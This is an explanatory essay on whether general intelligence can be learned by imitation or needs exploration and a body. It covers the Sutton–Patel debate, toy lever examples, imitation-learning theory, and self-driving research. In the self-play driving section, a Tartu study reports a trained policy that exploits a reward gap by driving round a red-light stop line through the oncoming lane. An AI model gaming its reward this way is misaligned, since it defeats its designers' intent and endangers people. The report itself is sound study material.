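# Can general intelligence be learned by imitation, or does it need exploration, practice and a body?

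## The question and the three claims inside it

A machine can learn to act through imitation learning, in which it copies what an expert did, or reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions itself and learns to repeat those that turn out well. Developers use both to train large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. The models first learn to continue text that people wrote, and developers then train them by reinforcement on tasks with a score.

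Researchers disagree about how far imitation can take a learner. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who worked on game-playing programs at Google DeepMind, argue that a system that only imitates people will not surpass them. They think intelligence comes from acting and observing the results. Some opponents answer that observation on a large enough scale supplies most of what intelligence needs. Others see imitation as the foundation that practice builds on. General intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of tasks, including tasks nobody prepared the learner for.

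### Copying actions and maximising reward

A policy is the rule, learned or written, that an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. The usual notation is π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. For a driver, s is the view of the road and a is a movement of the wheel or pedals. For a language model, s is the text so far and a is the next token (a word or part of one).

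A demonstration is a record of what an expert saw and did while performing a task, in other words a list of pairs (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on. Imitation learning means learning a policy from such records, without any measure of how well an action turned out. Behaviour cloning, its simplest form, trains a model to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw. The model contains adjustable numbers, its weights, which the formula writes as θ. Training looks for the weights that

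maximise Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The formula adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each action the expert took. If the expert braked at a red light and the model gave braking a probability of 0.5, that action adds log 0.5, or about −0.69, to the score. At a probability of 0.99, it adds about −0.01. The best possible score is zero, which a model reaches by giving a probability of 1 to every action the expert took, whether or not the action was wise. Pretraining, the first stage in building an LLM, applies the same formula to a vast quantity of text, with the next token as the action.

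Reinforcement learning (RL) has such a term. A reward is a number that the agent receives after acting, for instance 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one. If r_t is the reward at step t, training looks for the weights that

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where E is the average over everything that can happen while the agent follows its policy. Nobody supplies the right action. The agent acts, collects rewards, and shifts probability towards the actions that led to more of them. Often the reward arrives long after the action that earned it, and a common remedy is a value function, a learned prediction of how much reward is still to come. Sutton gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), the example of chess. Taking an opponent's piece raises the predicted chance of winning, and that rise reinforces the capture immediately, well before the game ends.

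Exploration means taking actions whose results are uncertain, to learn from them. Practice is broader. It means that the learner itself attempts a task repeatedly and gets feedback on the results. A pianist who plays the same eight bars forty times is practising but hardly exploring. Observation alone means learning from records of what others did or what happened, without choosing any of the actions. Embodiment means having sensors and effectors, physical or simulated, through which the learner's actions change what it senses. Mastery means performing at least as well as the best experts, reliably over repeated attempts.

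### Two levers

A machine has two levers. Lever A pays out a coin on 60% of pulls and lever B on 80%. A learner watches an expert who settled on A long ago and always pulls it.

The learner always faces the same situation, so its policy is a single number p, the probability of pulling B. Each demonstration adds log(1 − p) to the behaviour-cloning score, which is highest at p = 0. The learner therefore becomes a perfect copy and earns 0.6 coins per pull, and more demonstrations wouldn't change this. The records would look the same whether B paid every time or never, so no analysis of them could reveal what B pays. Adding the payoffs to the demonstrations doesn't help much, since the learner then finds out that A pays 60% of the time but still has no information about B.

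Under reinforcement learning, the score is 0.6(1 − p) + 0.8p, or 0.6 + 0.2p, which is highest at p = 1. The learner does not know these percentages and has to estimate them by pulling the levers. If it already knows that A pays 60% of the time and tries B ten times, it has an 88% chance of seeing seven or more payouts, which would suggest that B is better. If it starts with no knowledge and pulls each lever ten times, B comes out ahead 78% of the time. With fifty pulls of each, that rises to about 98%. Trying B could also have lost money. If B paid only 40% of the time, ten pulls of it would earn two fewer coins on average than ten pulls of A. Reinforcement learning also does not guarantee that the learner will explore. An agent that starts at p = 0 and never departs from its policy will keep earning an average of 0.6 coins per pull, because none of its rewards will show that B pays more.

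A learner can also find B without touching either lever, if earlier players recorded every pull and its payoff in a notebook. The learner compares the two levers' average payoffs and picks B. This is learning by observation alone, and it works because the notebook has good coverage, meaning that it includes the actions and results that matter. Without the payoffs, the notebook is far less useful. If the earlier players pulled B 30% of the time, a learner that clones them will do the same, earn 0.66 coins per pull, and have no reason to prefer either lever.

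A copy can sometimes beat the person it copies. An expert who knows that B is better but pulls A by mistake 30% of the time earns 0.74 coins on average. A learner that clones this expert and then always takes the expert's most probable action will pull B every time and earn 0.8. The learner removes the expert's mistakes, but the preference for B was already in the demonstrations.

### The argument for experience

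In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), Silver and Sutton argued generally that imitation alone will not produce superhuman ability in many important fields. Sutton took the argument much further in the interview with Patel. Some of the premises are stronger than others.

Sutton starts from a definition he likes, by the computer scientist John McCarthy, of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He told Patel that a system that predicts tokens doesn't influence the tokens it receives, so prediction isn't a goal in his sense, and that without a goal no action is better or worse than another. This correctly describes the behaviour-cloning formula, but the resulting policy can still achieve things. A program that copies chess masters closely enough will deliver checkmates, because the masters were trying to. However, it has no way to find out that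 another move would have been better, which was the learner's problem with lever B.

Sutton also argues that LLMs lack a ground truth, not only a goal. By a world model he means something that predicts what will happen after an action in a given situation. He thinks LLMs instead mimic people, who do have world models, by predicting what a person would say. Patel objects that next-token prediction is a prediction followed by a correction, and that anyone can ask a model to predict a user's reply. Sutton answers that the next token is the model's own action, while the user's reply is the world's response to that action, and that a surprising reply will not change the model.

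Two separate complaints are mixed up here. The first is that the model learned from text instead of from consequences. The second is that its weights stay fixed once people are using it. Fixed weights don't make a system an imitator, since a chess program that learned by playing millions of games against itself can have them too. The second complaint is also hard to reconcile with a footnote in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, where Silver and Sutton define an RL algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error through any means. They include in-context learning, in which a model adapts to feedback within a session without changing its weights. By that definition, a language model that runs its code, reads the error message and tries something else is already learning from experience, though only until the session ends.

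Silver and Sutton also write that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will. Their estimate concerns how long imitation can keep improving models more than whether it works. In a joint interview with his former student Khurram Javed, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton called it "a big mistake" to try to get around the shortage with synthetic data, meaning artificial examples made for training. Javed's reason was that somebody has to judge which synthetic data are any good. For example, experts would have to work out the right data to train a drone that steers by echolocation, as a bat does, while a drone that flies about and listens generates its own.

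The argument depends mostly on the premise that new knowledge lies outside human data. Nobody can copy a theorem that nobody has proved or a technology that nobody has built. Silver and Sutton illustrate this with the history of physics. An agent trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, one trained 1,000 years ago by God, and one trained 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. To get past each of these explanations, people had to make hypotheses, run experiments and revise their principles. This is lever B on the scale of a civilisation, and the premise seems hard to dispute for empirical science.

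Mathematics is a less clear case, since a new theorem can follow from axioms that everybody knows. Sutton conceded this to Patel, describing mathematics as closer to planning, which works out the consequences of assumptions, whereas the consequences in the empirical world have to be learned. Still, somebody looking for a proof tries many steps that fail. AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that Silver and Sutton cite as an early success of the experiential approach, began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more through its own attempts.

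Silver and Sutton also see a limit to one common kind of reinforcement learning. Developers often reward LLMs according to what human raters prefer. If raters judge an action before seeing its consequences, they will not reward a good strategy that they fail to recognise as good. Silver and Sutton ask for grounded rewards, which come from what the action does in the world. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty gives a grounded reward, while someone who only reads the recipe and scores it does not. Silver and Sutton do not object to people being involved, and remark that a dog learns entirely from experience, which includes people.

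### Imitation as a starting point

Patel put the main counter-argument to Sutton early in the interview. He argued that imitation gives a model a prior, a set of reasonable first guesses about how to approach a problem. Those guesses let the model get some answers right, and reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce until it does.

Imitation can make rewards frequent enough to learn from. Suppose a task has twenty steps and gives a reward only if every step is right. An agent that picks the right step one time in ten will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice it never sees a reward and never learns. If imitation raises the chance of a right step to nine in ten, the agent succeeds about once in eight attempts. Rewards for partial progress, or a good value function, would narrow the gap, but somebody or something has to provide them.

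Sutton rejected the idea, saying that a prior has to be about something, and that where there is no right thing to say, there is no truth for the initial belief to approximate. This seems to miss Patel's proposal. Sutton himself added that people can supply prior knowledge in reinforcement learning because reward gives a way to check it, and the same is true of a pretrained model that goes on to reinforcement learning. "Pull A" is a poor guess about the two levers, but it can be tested once the coins count as reward.

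Sutton's other answer was historical. Patel asked why one could not start with an LLM and then learn from experience. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge is not bad in principle but has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers get attached to that knowledge and methods that scale with computing power overtake them. This is the thesis of his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. The argument is about the habits of research communities, which could in theory improve.

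Patel gave a fuller reply a few days after the interview, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025). He borrowed a comparison of pretraining data with fossil fuels, which run out but were a necessary step between water wheels and solar panels. He pointed to AlphaGo, which started from human Go games and still became superhuman, though AlphaZero became stronger without them. He also argued that imitation is just RL with a very short horizon, in which the model guesses one token and gets a reward based on the probability it gave the actual next token.

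That last point is mathematically correct, but it is a smaller concession than it seems. Behaviour cloning can be treated as a game with a reward, but the reward is for agreeing with the expert. In the lever example, the reward for agreement is 1 for A and 0 for B, while the machine's rewards are 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, so imitation favours the worse lever. Whether imitation helps therefore depends on how often the experts were right, and they were right in most of what people write down about arithmetic or cooking rice.

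Patel agreed with Sutton that LLMs do not learn while in use. He also agreed that a reward at the end of an episode carries very little information (at most one bit for a lever that either pays out or doesn't), even though an LLM's episode can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and that animals clearly get much more information from what they sense along the way. Patel even expected that if LLMs reach general intelligence first, the systems they build next will follow Sutton's plan.

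In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy doubted Sutton's view that animals prove learning from experience is enough. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It would not get very far if it started by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning agent does. Most of the skill must already be in the brain that its genes build, and evolution put it there. AI developers cannot rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on text from the internet. Karpathy calls this pretraining "our crappy evolution" because it is a rough way to give billions of weights a sensible starting point before reinforcement learning begins. He describes the result as more of a ghost than an animal, an imperfect replica distilled from human documents.

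The comparison has a weakness that Patel raised with Karpathy in a later conversation. The blogger thezvi's summary, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, is that evolution has to fit everything into about three gigabytes of DNA, so it passes on something closer to a method for finding knowledge than to the knowledge itself. Pretraining passes on a great deal of knowledge but, if Sutton is right, not much of a method. The zebra suggests that evolution passes on more than a method. How much more is a question for biologists, and it matters here because the more an animal inherits, the less we can conclude from its abilities about learning from scratch.

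By late 2026 Sutton and Silver both had companies pursuing their view, and Sutton had narrowed his version of it. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a 2026 speech in which he described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, and said that ordinary generative AI lacks the evaluation. He listed AlphaGo, AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code among systems capable of true discovery, since a game result, a proof checker or a software test evaluates what they produce. All three began with human data, so this comes close to Patel's position. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Silver's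 company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion and is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning.

### Ceiling, exploration, body

This question contains three claims: that what can be learned by imitation is limited, that exploration is necessary, and that a body is necessary. People who argue about it tend to conflate them, but each can be true or false independently of the others, and different evidence bears on each.

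A demonstrator's average performance is not a strict limit on imitation, since the expert with the unsteady hand earned 0.74 coins and the copy earned 0.8. A learner that copies many experts, each good at something different, can also end up with a wider range of skills than any of them. The defensible claim about the limits of imitation is that a learner that sees only actions, and not their results, has no grounds for preferring an action its experts had no tendency to choose. A system trained only on demonstrations would be evidence against this claim if it reliably found such actions and did better by taking them.

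"Exploration is necessary" can mean that this learner must explore, or that someone must have explored. The notebook example refutes the stronger reading for the two levers, since the notebook's reader finds B without pulling either one. It doesn't refute the weaker reading, because an earlier player had to try B before there was a payoff to write down. Patel gave a human example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes a long series of steps, from making the bait to treating the meat so that it isn't poisonous, and no individual could reason them all out. A young hunter copies the elders, and the trial and error happened generations ago. Sutton, who denies that imitation is a basic learning process in animals, told Patel that he saw the case the same way, and called such learning a small thing on top of trial and error.

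Sutton's own plans for machines rely on the same distinction. He observed that every human child has to learn about the world afresh, whereas a digital learner could do it once and its makers could copy the result into the next machine, which would then have skills it never explored to acquire. He bases his case for continued exploration on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that no stock of knowledge covers everything a particular agent will meet. In the Sequoia Capital interview, his examples are the wear in one robot's motors and the thoughts of the person across the table. If he is right, a machine can inherit what is common to many lives but has to find out the rest for itself. The real disagreement between Sutton and Patel is over how large the rest is and whether a learner can get it by reading about its surroundings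 within a session.

Of the three claims, the one about bodies gets the least support from Silver and Sutton's argument. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that an agent which learns from experience could be a robot but "could live entirely on the internet", for example by learning to route data packets better. In *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), a Chinese press interview, he also describes a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, a project to develop machines sturdy enough for months of physical trial and error. He presents a body as one way to get experience, without suggesting that it is the only way.

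Read loosely, the definition of embodiment would cover even the packet router, because its actions change the delays it measures. The claim that intelligence needs a body would then add nothing to the claim that it needs exploration. The two are distinct only if a body means one that moves through a real or simulated space, and the claim is that some understanding is impossible without it. A program that learns Go by playing against itself explores a great deal without such a body, while a patient who watches films from a hospital bed has a body but explores very little.

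## Self-driving cars: how small copying errors accumulate

Unlike the learner at the two levers, who always faced the same situation, a driver changes what they see next with every movement of the wheel. If a system trained to imitate an expert driver steers slightly wrong, it soon ends up in a position the expert was never in. It has no demonstrations of what to do there, so it is likely to steer wrong again.

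Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University met this problem in the late 1980s with ALVINN, one of the first neural networks to steer a vehicle. ALVINN was a small network that followed the road using camera and laser range data (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, *ChauffeurNet*, 2018), and it learned by behaviour cloning. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of them contain hardly any examples of a vehicle heading for the verge and steering back. Pomerleau had to create artificial examples to teach the network this correction. He shifted the camera images sideways, so that the road looked as it would from a vehicle out of position, and paired each shifted image with the steering that would return the vehicle to its lane.

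### From one wrong action to εT²

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much damage such errors can do. Suppose a drive has T steps, and each step carries a penalty between 0 (all is well) and 1 (the car is in a ditch). The damage is the copy's total penalty for the drive minus the expert's. Let ε be the copy's error rate, the share of steps on which it would choose a different action from the expert, measured in the situations the expert gets into.

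1. Until its first wrong action, the copy is exactly where the expert would have been, so it has cost nothing extra.
2. Let ε_t be the chance of a wrong action at step t in the expert's situations. The chance that the first wrong action comes at step t is then at most ε_t.
3. From there on the demonstrations may be no guide at all. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, and there are at most T of them.
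4. The extra cost is therefore at most ε₁T + ε₂T + … + ε_T·T. Since ε is the average of the ε_t, they add up to εT, and the bound is εT².

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 out of a possible 100, so a copy that is right 99.9% of the time could lose a tenth of the drive. The loss is that large only if all the errors fall on the first step, so that one drive in ten goes into the ditch immediately and stays there. If errors are equally likely at every step and each one is still fatal, the expected loss is about 5. Both figures grow roughly with the square of the drive's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that Ross and Bagnell found problems, each with only three possible situations, where the loss does grow this fast.

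Most mistakes on a road are not fatal. Suppose that one wrong action adds at most μ to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. A drive in which the copy controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest differs from one in which the copy hands over a step earlier only in who chooses the action at step t. Their costs therefore differ by at most μ times the chance that the copy chooses wrongly at that step. Adding up these differences for every t gives the difference in cost between the copy driving alone and the expert driving alone. This total is at most μεT, which is 0.1 if μ = 1, a hundredth of the earlier bound.

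For this better bound, ε has to be the error rate in the situations that the copy reaches, and ordinary demonstrations contain no data about those. The improvement also depends on mistakes being recoverable. If a single wrong action can ruin the whole drive, μ can be as large as T and the bound is εT² again.

### Asking the expert again

In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), an algorithm that supplies the missing data. As *OPTED* (2026) describes it, the algorithm runs the current policy, has an expert label the situations it visited with the right action, adds them to the training set, retrains the policy and repeats. Because the policy itself is driving, the data includes the mistakes it actually makes, which Pomerleau had to guess for his network. If the policy drifts to the left, the expert labels that moment "steer right", and the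 next version has an example of recovery to learn from.

This is interactive imitation. The learner has to act, but only so that the expert's answers cover the right situations. It receives no reward and is no more likely than before to find an action the expert would not have chosen.

The main difficulty is how much of the expert's time this takes. Somebody has to say how they would steer in thousands of scenes they aren't driving through, or sit in a car that makes mistakes. *OPTED* replaces the expert with a program that acts as the teacher. Training a camera-based driver by reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, because it needs a huge number of exploratory steps and a simulator has to render images for each one, so *OPTED* uses a teacher that doesn't need rendered images. The camera-based student, which has already learned from human recordings, drives through reconstructed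 scenes and learns from the teacher's labels.

### Sixty days of driving was not enough

Bansal and colleagues, at Google Brain and the driverless-car company Waymo, trained a network on roughly 30 million examples of expert driving, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving. They also made the network's task easier. A separate perception system drew a map of the scene from above, with the road, the traffic lights, the other vehicles and the intended route. The network only had to predict the car's next ten positions, 0.2 seconds apart, and another program turned those positions into steering and braking. Even so, a network trained only to copy the expert drivers would get stuck behind a vehicle parked in a narrow street, or hit it.

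The researchers wanted a remedy that needed neither an expert on call nor reinforcement learning, so they made three changes to the training. First, they took recorded stretches of driving, moved the car by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees at the midpoint, and fitted a smooth path back to where the real driver had gone. Second, they added penalties to the training score for predicted positions that overlapped another vehicle or left the road. Third, they left the imitation part out of the score for a random half of the examples.

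Bansal and colleagues ran each simulated test in 20 variations. When the car started off-centre on the approach to a bend, the pure clone never recovered. The version trained on the altered paths recovered in half of the variations, and the versions that also put less weight on imitation recovered in all of them. The final network hit a parked car in its way in 10% of runs, while every other version hit it in about half. The final network was less good at following a slow car, because it sometimes tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road. The researchers then let it drive a real car through turns and stop signs.

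On 10,000 recorded examples, the pure clone predicted the expert's path more accurately than the final network did, but it drove far worse. So a low ε on the expert's situations is a poor guide to what happens when the policy is in control.

Bansal and colleagues describe their work as pushing the limits of what recorded data can do without RL. But nothing in the recordings indicated that collisions are bad. Programmers added that information through the penalties, so the network never had to crash to learn it. The researchers expected that a learner would have to explore in simulation to handle merging and other situations that depend on how people react.

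### The brake light on the dashboard

Copying errors can also arise when a clone picks up on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of what causes it. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine named this causal confusion in 2019. In their example, a light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. Once it is driving, the light never comes on, because nobody has braked, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. A clone that can't see the dashboard has less information but drives better, because it has to rely on the road.

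More recordings of the same kind won't necessarily help, because the brake light comes on with braking in all of them. The problem also barely shows in the error rate. Suppose a driver brakes once every hundred steps, for ten steps at a time, and the light lags the pedal by one step. A policy that follows the light is right on 98 of the hundred steps, but it is wrong on the two that matter most, when braking should start and when it should end.

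ChauffeurNet had a similar problem. One of its inputs was the car's recent path, and a network can learn to use the car's slowing down, rather than the stop sign, as its cue to stop. When such a network drives, the car never starts to slow. Bansal and colleagues hid the recent path in half of the training examples, and the final network behaved correctly in all 20 simulated scenes with and without stop signs. In 2026, KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* still listed the "copycat problem", a common name for cloning the expert's previous action, as one of the two main challenges in training a driving policy.

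Acting helps here too. The first time the light-following car fails to brake for a pedestrian, a DAgger expert labels the scene "brake" while the light is off. The light is then no longer a reliable clue, because the learner's own action has separated it from the need to brake, and the two always went together in the recordings.

### When the square disappears

The εT² bound limits how much performance a copy could lose at a given error rate. Foster and colleagues instead calculated how much it can lose after learning from n recorded drives, and their result is much more favourable to plain imitation.

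A simplified case shows why. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner chooses from a finite list of candidate policies that includes the expert's own. The learner rejects every candidate that disagrees with any recorded action. A candidate that departs from the expert at some point in a fraction p of drives has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of surviving n recordings, which is less than e^(−pn). With a million candidates and 10,000 recorded drives, we can be 99% sure that no surviving candidate departs from the expert in more than about 0.18% of drives. Even if every departure counts as an error on all 100 steps, the expected loss is at most about 0.18. Treating the 0.18% as an error rate per step and multiplying it by T², as in the older argument, gives a bound of 18.

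The saving comes from counting whole drives as right or wrong instead of averaging over their steps. The logarithmic score from the previous section (log loss, when one minimises its negative) does the same for policies that give probabilities, because the sum of the logarithms over a drive is the logarithm of the probability of its whole sequence of actions. For an expert who never varies, Foster and colleagues prove that the loss is at most of the order of

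R · log(number of candidates) / n

where R is the largest total reward a drive can bring. If R is fixed, the length of the drive drops out entirely. If every step can bring up to one unit, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T, which is what DAgger achieves when mistakes are recoverable.

This result depends mainly on two assumptions. The list of candidate policies has to contain the expert's, and the learner has to use the same weights at every step, which theorists call parameter sharing. If each step has a separate policy, the logarithm of the number of possible combinations grows with T, and the bound on the copy's shortfall again grows with the square of T. A single network that drives the whole way satisfies the second assumption. Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, an interactive expert brings no general improvement, even in easy environments.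 In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not increase the copy's shortfall.

They think interaction probably does help in practice, and that existing theory is too coarse to explain why. If the expert acts with some randomness, error can also grow with the square of the drive's length again, unless mistakes are recoverable in a suitable sense. For cars, the assumption that the network can reproduce the expert looks more doubtful than the assumption that the expert doesn't act randomly. ChauffeurNet's input covered only 64 metres ahead, so no setting of its weights could reproduce a driver's reaction to something 100 metres away.

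### When errors grow exponentially

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reach a much more pessimistic result. A language model or a chess program can choose exactly the token or move that the expert chose, but a steering angle is a real number, and a trained network will almost never output exactly the recorded one. Since every drive is therefore slightly wrong, the useful measure is whether small deviations shrink or grow, not how many whole drives are right.

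Suppose a copy adds one millimetre of error at each step. If the car and its steering together shrink the existing deviation by 10% per step, the total deviation never exceeds a centimetre. If they enlarge it by 10% per step, the car is 138 metres off after a hundred steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that a copy can fall into the second case even under conditions that look harmless. The system they consider is stable both by itself and under the expert's control, so disturbances die out. The expert is deterministic and reacts smoothly to changes. Yet in some problems of this kind, any smooth, deterministic copy makes errors when it is in control that are exponentially larger, as T grows, than its errors on the expert's data. The proof uses two systems, each with an expert whose way of steering stabilises that system but destabilises the other. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations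 which system it is in. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. The result covers every method that has only the expert's data, including reinforcement learning from recordings.

The two papers do not contradict each other. Foster and colleagues' result assumes that the learner can match the expert exactly, or with a probability it can measure, and Simchowitz and colleagues show that this isn't possible with continuous actions. The result for text and board games therefore does not apply to steering. Rounding the controls to a grid doesn't fully solve the problem, because the policies the learner can choose from then no longer include the human driver's.

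One way around the theorem is to predict several actions at once and carry them out without new observations in between, which roboticists call action chunking. In a stable system, this gives errors time to die out before the policy reacts to them. On a hard example that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed, ordinary cloning did badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better, and running it in chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Even so, sending no control signal at all did better than any of the learned policies. Chunking also depends on the system being stable, and a car with its wheel held still will not return to the middle of the lane by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in an unstable system, no method of learning from ordinary demonstrations can prevent errors from growing exponentially.

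With better data, plain behaviour cloning can keep copying errors small, even where the system would be unstable without control. This holds if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert reliably brings the system back to it. Adding noise to the expert's controls is a natural way to get such data, because the recordings then show the expert correcting disturbances. However, the noise has to push the car in the directions in which the copy will later err, which would be dangerous on a busy road. Pomerleau's shifted images and ChauffeurNet's altered paths provide some of the same benefit without endangering anyone.

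### Adding a penalty for crashing

Waymo's researchers then combined imitation with reinforcement learning. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their training score is a weighted sum of the two formulas from the previous section, expected reward and the log-probability of the expert's actions. The reward only penalised the car for coming within a metre of another object or too close to the edge of the road. The car had to learn everything else about good driving by imitation.

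The study tested four kinds of training in simulation and counted a run as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. The figures below are for versions trained on the hardest tenth of the data, meaning the scenes that a separate model had rated most likely to lead to a collision.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
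|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The second row shows a method in which the copy drives in simulation and learns to make its whole drive resemble a human one. The combination failed 38% less often than this method in the hardest scenes but had no advantage across all scenes. This supports Lu and colleagues' view that imitation is enough where data are plentiful and that reward matters where they are scarce.

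The combination also covered less distance than the imitators, so some of its safety may come from driving cautiously. A small extra reward for progress largely fixed this without much loss of safety. The test also put the combination at a disadvantage, because the other cars replayed their recorded movements and could not react. In 15 of the 40 failures that Lu and colleagues inspected, one of these cars ran into the learner because the learner was not where the human driver had been.

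Reinforcement learning alone did badly here, with abrupt swerves and little progress. These results reflect this reward and this amount of practice more than the method, since the reward gave the car no credit for making progress.

### No human drivers at all

Three years later, a team at Apple trained a driving policy without any demonstrations. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simulator called Gigaflow, in which up to 150 road users share a map. The same policy controls all of them, from lorries to pedestrians, and learns from all their experience at once, a method called self-play. The policy started with no driving skill and drove 1.6 billion kilometres, equal to 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. That is more than 50,000 times as much driving as ChauffeurNet learned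 from.

The simulator gives each driver different reward weights so that they don't all behave alike. Some are cautious, many will run a red light, and a few will drive against traffic. No driver has access to another's weights, so the policy has to handle other drivers without advance information about how they behave.

The finished policy beat the best specialised systems on three standard benchmarks without training on any of them. On Waymax, which uses scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it caused and could have avoided only five of them. In long simulated drives it averaged more than three million kilometres between incidents. They compare this with the roughly 829,000 kilometres that American drivers travel per police-reported crash, but the two figures are hard to compare because every other car in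 the simulation was running the same policy, set to prioritise safety.

Gigaflow shows that a driving policy can become very good without copying anyone, but not that it can drive a real car. All the tests were in simulation, and the policy received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles instead of having to find them in camera images. The reward also drew on people's knowledge of driving. It penalised the car for running red lights and stop signs and encouraged it to keep to its lane.

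A group at the University of Tartu showed how much depends on those details when it tried the same approach on a map of its own city. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained networks about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's on at most 630 years of driving. Their networks scored about 30 out of 100 on one benchmark where Gigaflow scored 93. The larger of the two networks had few collisions but often broke traffic rules. It had no reward for halting at stop signs, and generally did so only when another vehicle was coming. Through exploration, it also learned to exploit a gap between the reward and what its designers intended. In 16% of the red-light violations they inspected, the car went round the stop line through the oncoming lane, because the simulator drew the line across the car's own lane only.

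### Which side of the road

Self-play cannot teach a driving policy which conventions people follow. Keeping left works as well as keeping right if everybody does it, so a policy that meets only copies of itself has no way to learn which side people have chosen. This is the reverse of the lever problem, in which the copier at lever A had no information about an action its expert never took.

Designers can write such conventions into the reward, as Gigaflow's did, or get them from a few demonstrations. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave their policy a simple reward of +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road. They also trained a second policy to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, then froze it. During about 60 years of simulated self-play, they penalized the main policy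 for differing from the frozen one in the situations the main policy reached.

They then tested the policy among replayed human drivers. Pure self-play caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes, and self-play with the half-hour clone in 0.7%. A leading imitation method caused one in 1.6% after learning from 52 days of human driving, and in 12.5% when it had only the same half hour. Adding the clone made the car leave the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes against 0.6% for pure self-play. Because the replayed drivers could not react, the test measures how well the policy fits in with what people did better than it measures how people would respond to it. Even so, half an hour of imitation greatly helped a learner that had already practised for decades, though it achieved very little on its own.

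### What developers combine in 2025 and 2026

Waymo no longer relies on imitation alone either. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a single large model underlies the Driver, which controls the car, the Simulator, and the Critic, which judges how well the car drove. Large "teacher" versions train smaller "student" versions, and the Simulator and the Critic together power what the company calls its inner learning loop. The blogger bengravell, in *Waymo AI*, interprets this as reinforcement learning, with the Driver as the policy, the Simulator as the environment and the Critic as the reward. The amount of simulated practice fits that reading. Waymo reported nearly 200 million real driverless miles and billions of simulated miles in a company statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026).

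Waymo does not rely on the trained Driver alone. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues against systems in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because it is hard to tell how they reach a decision. A second AI system in Waymo's cars checks every path the Driver proposes. Srikanth Thirumalai, who wrote the post, told Axios that even the best models hallucinate and that a car has no refresh button (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). PlusAI (2026), which makes software for driverless trucks, describes a similar arrangement. Its planner learns by self-play "anchored in real miles", and a separate safety layer screens the candidate paths for collisions.

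Recent research combines imitation and reinforcement learning in different ways. *CLEAR* (2026) starts with a model that has learned to drive from recordings, and uses reinforcement learning only to learn corrections to the path and speed it proposes. *Apollo World* (2026), on building simulated worlds for driving, adds rewards because imitation doesn't directly penalise collisions, but keeps the imitation terms so that behaviour stays close to the recordings. *SPACeR* (2025) starts with self-play and uses a large imitation model to keep it human-like.

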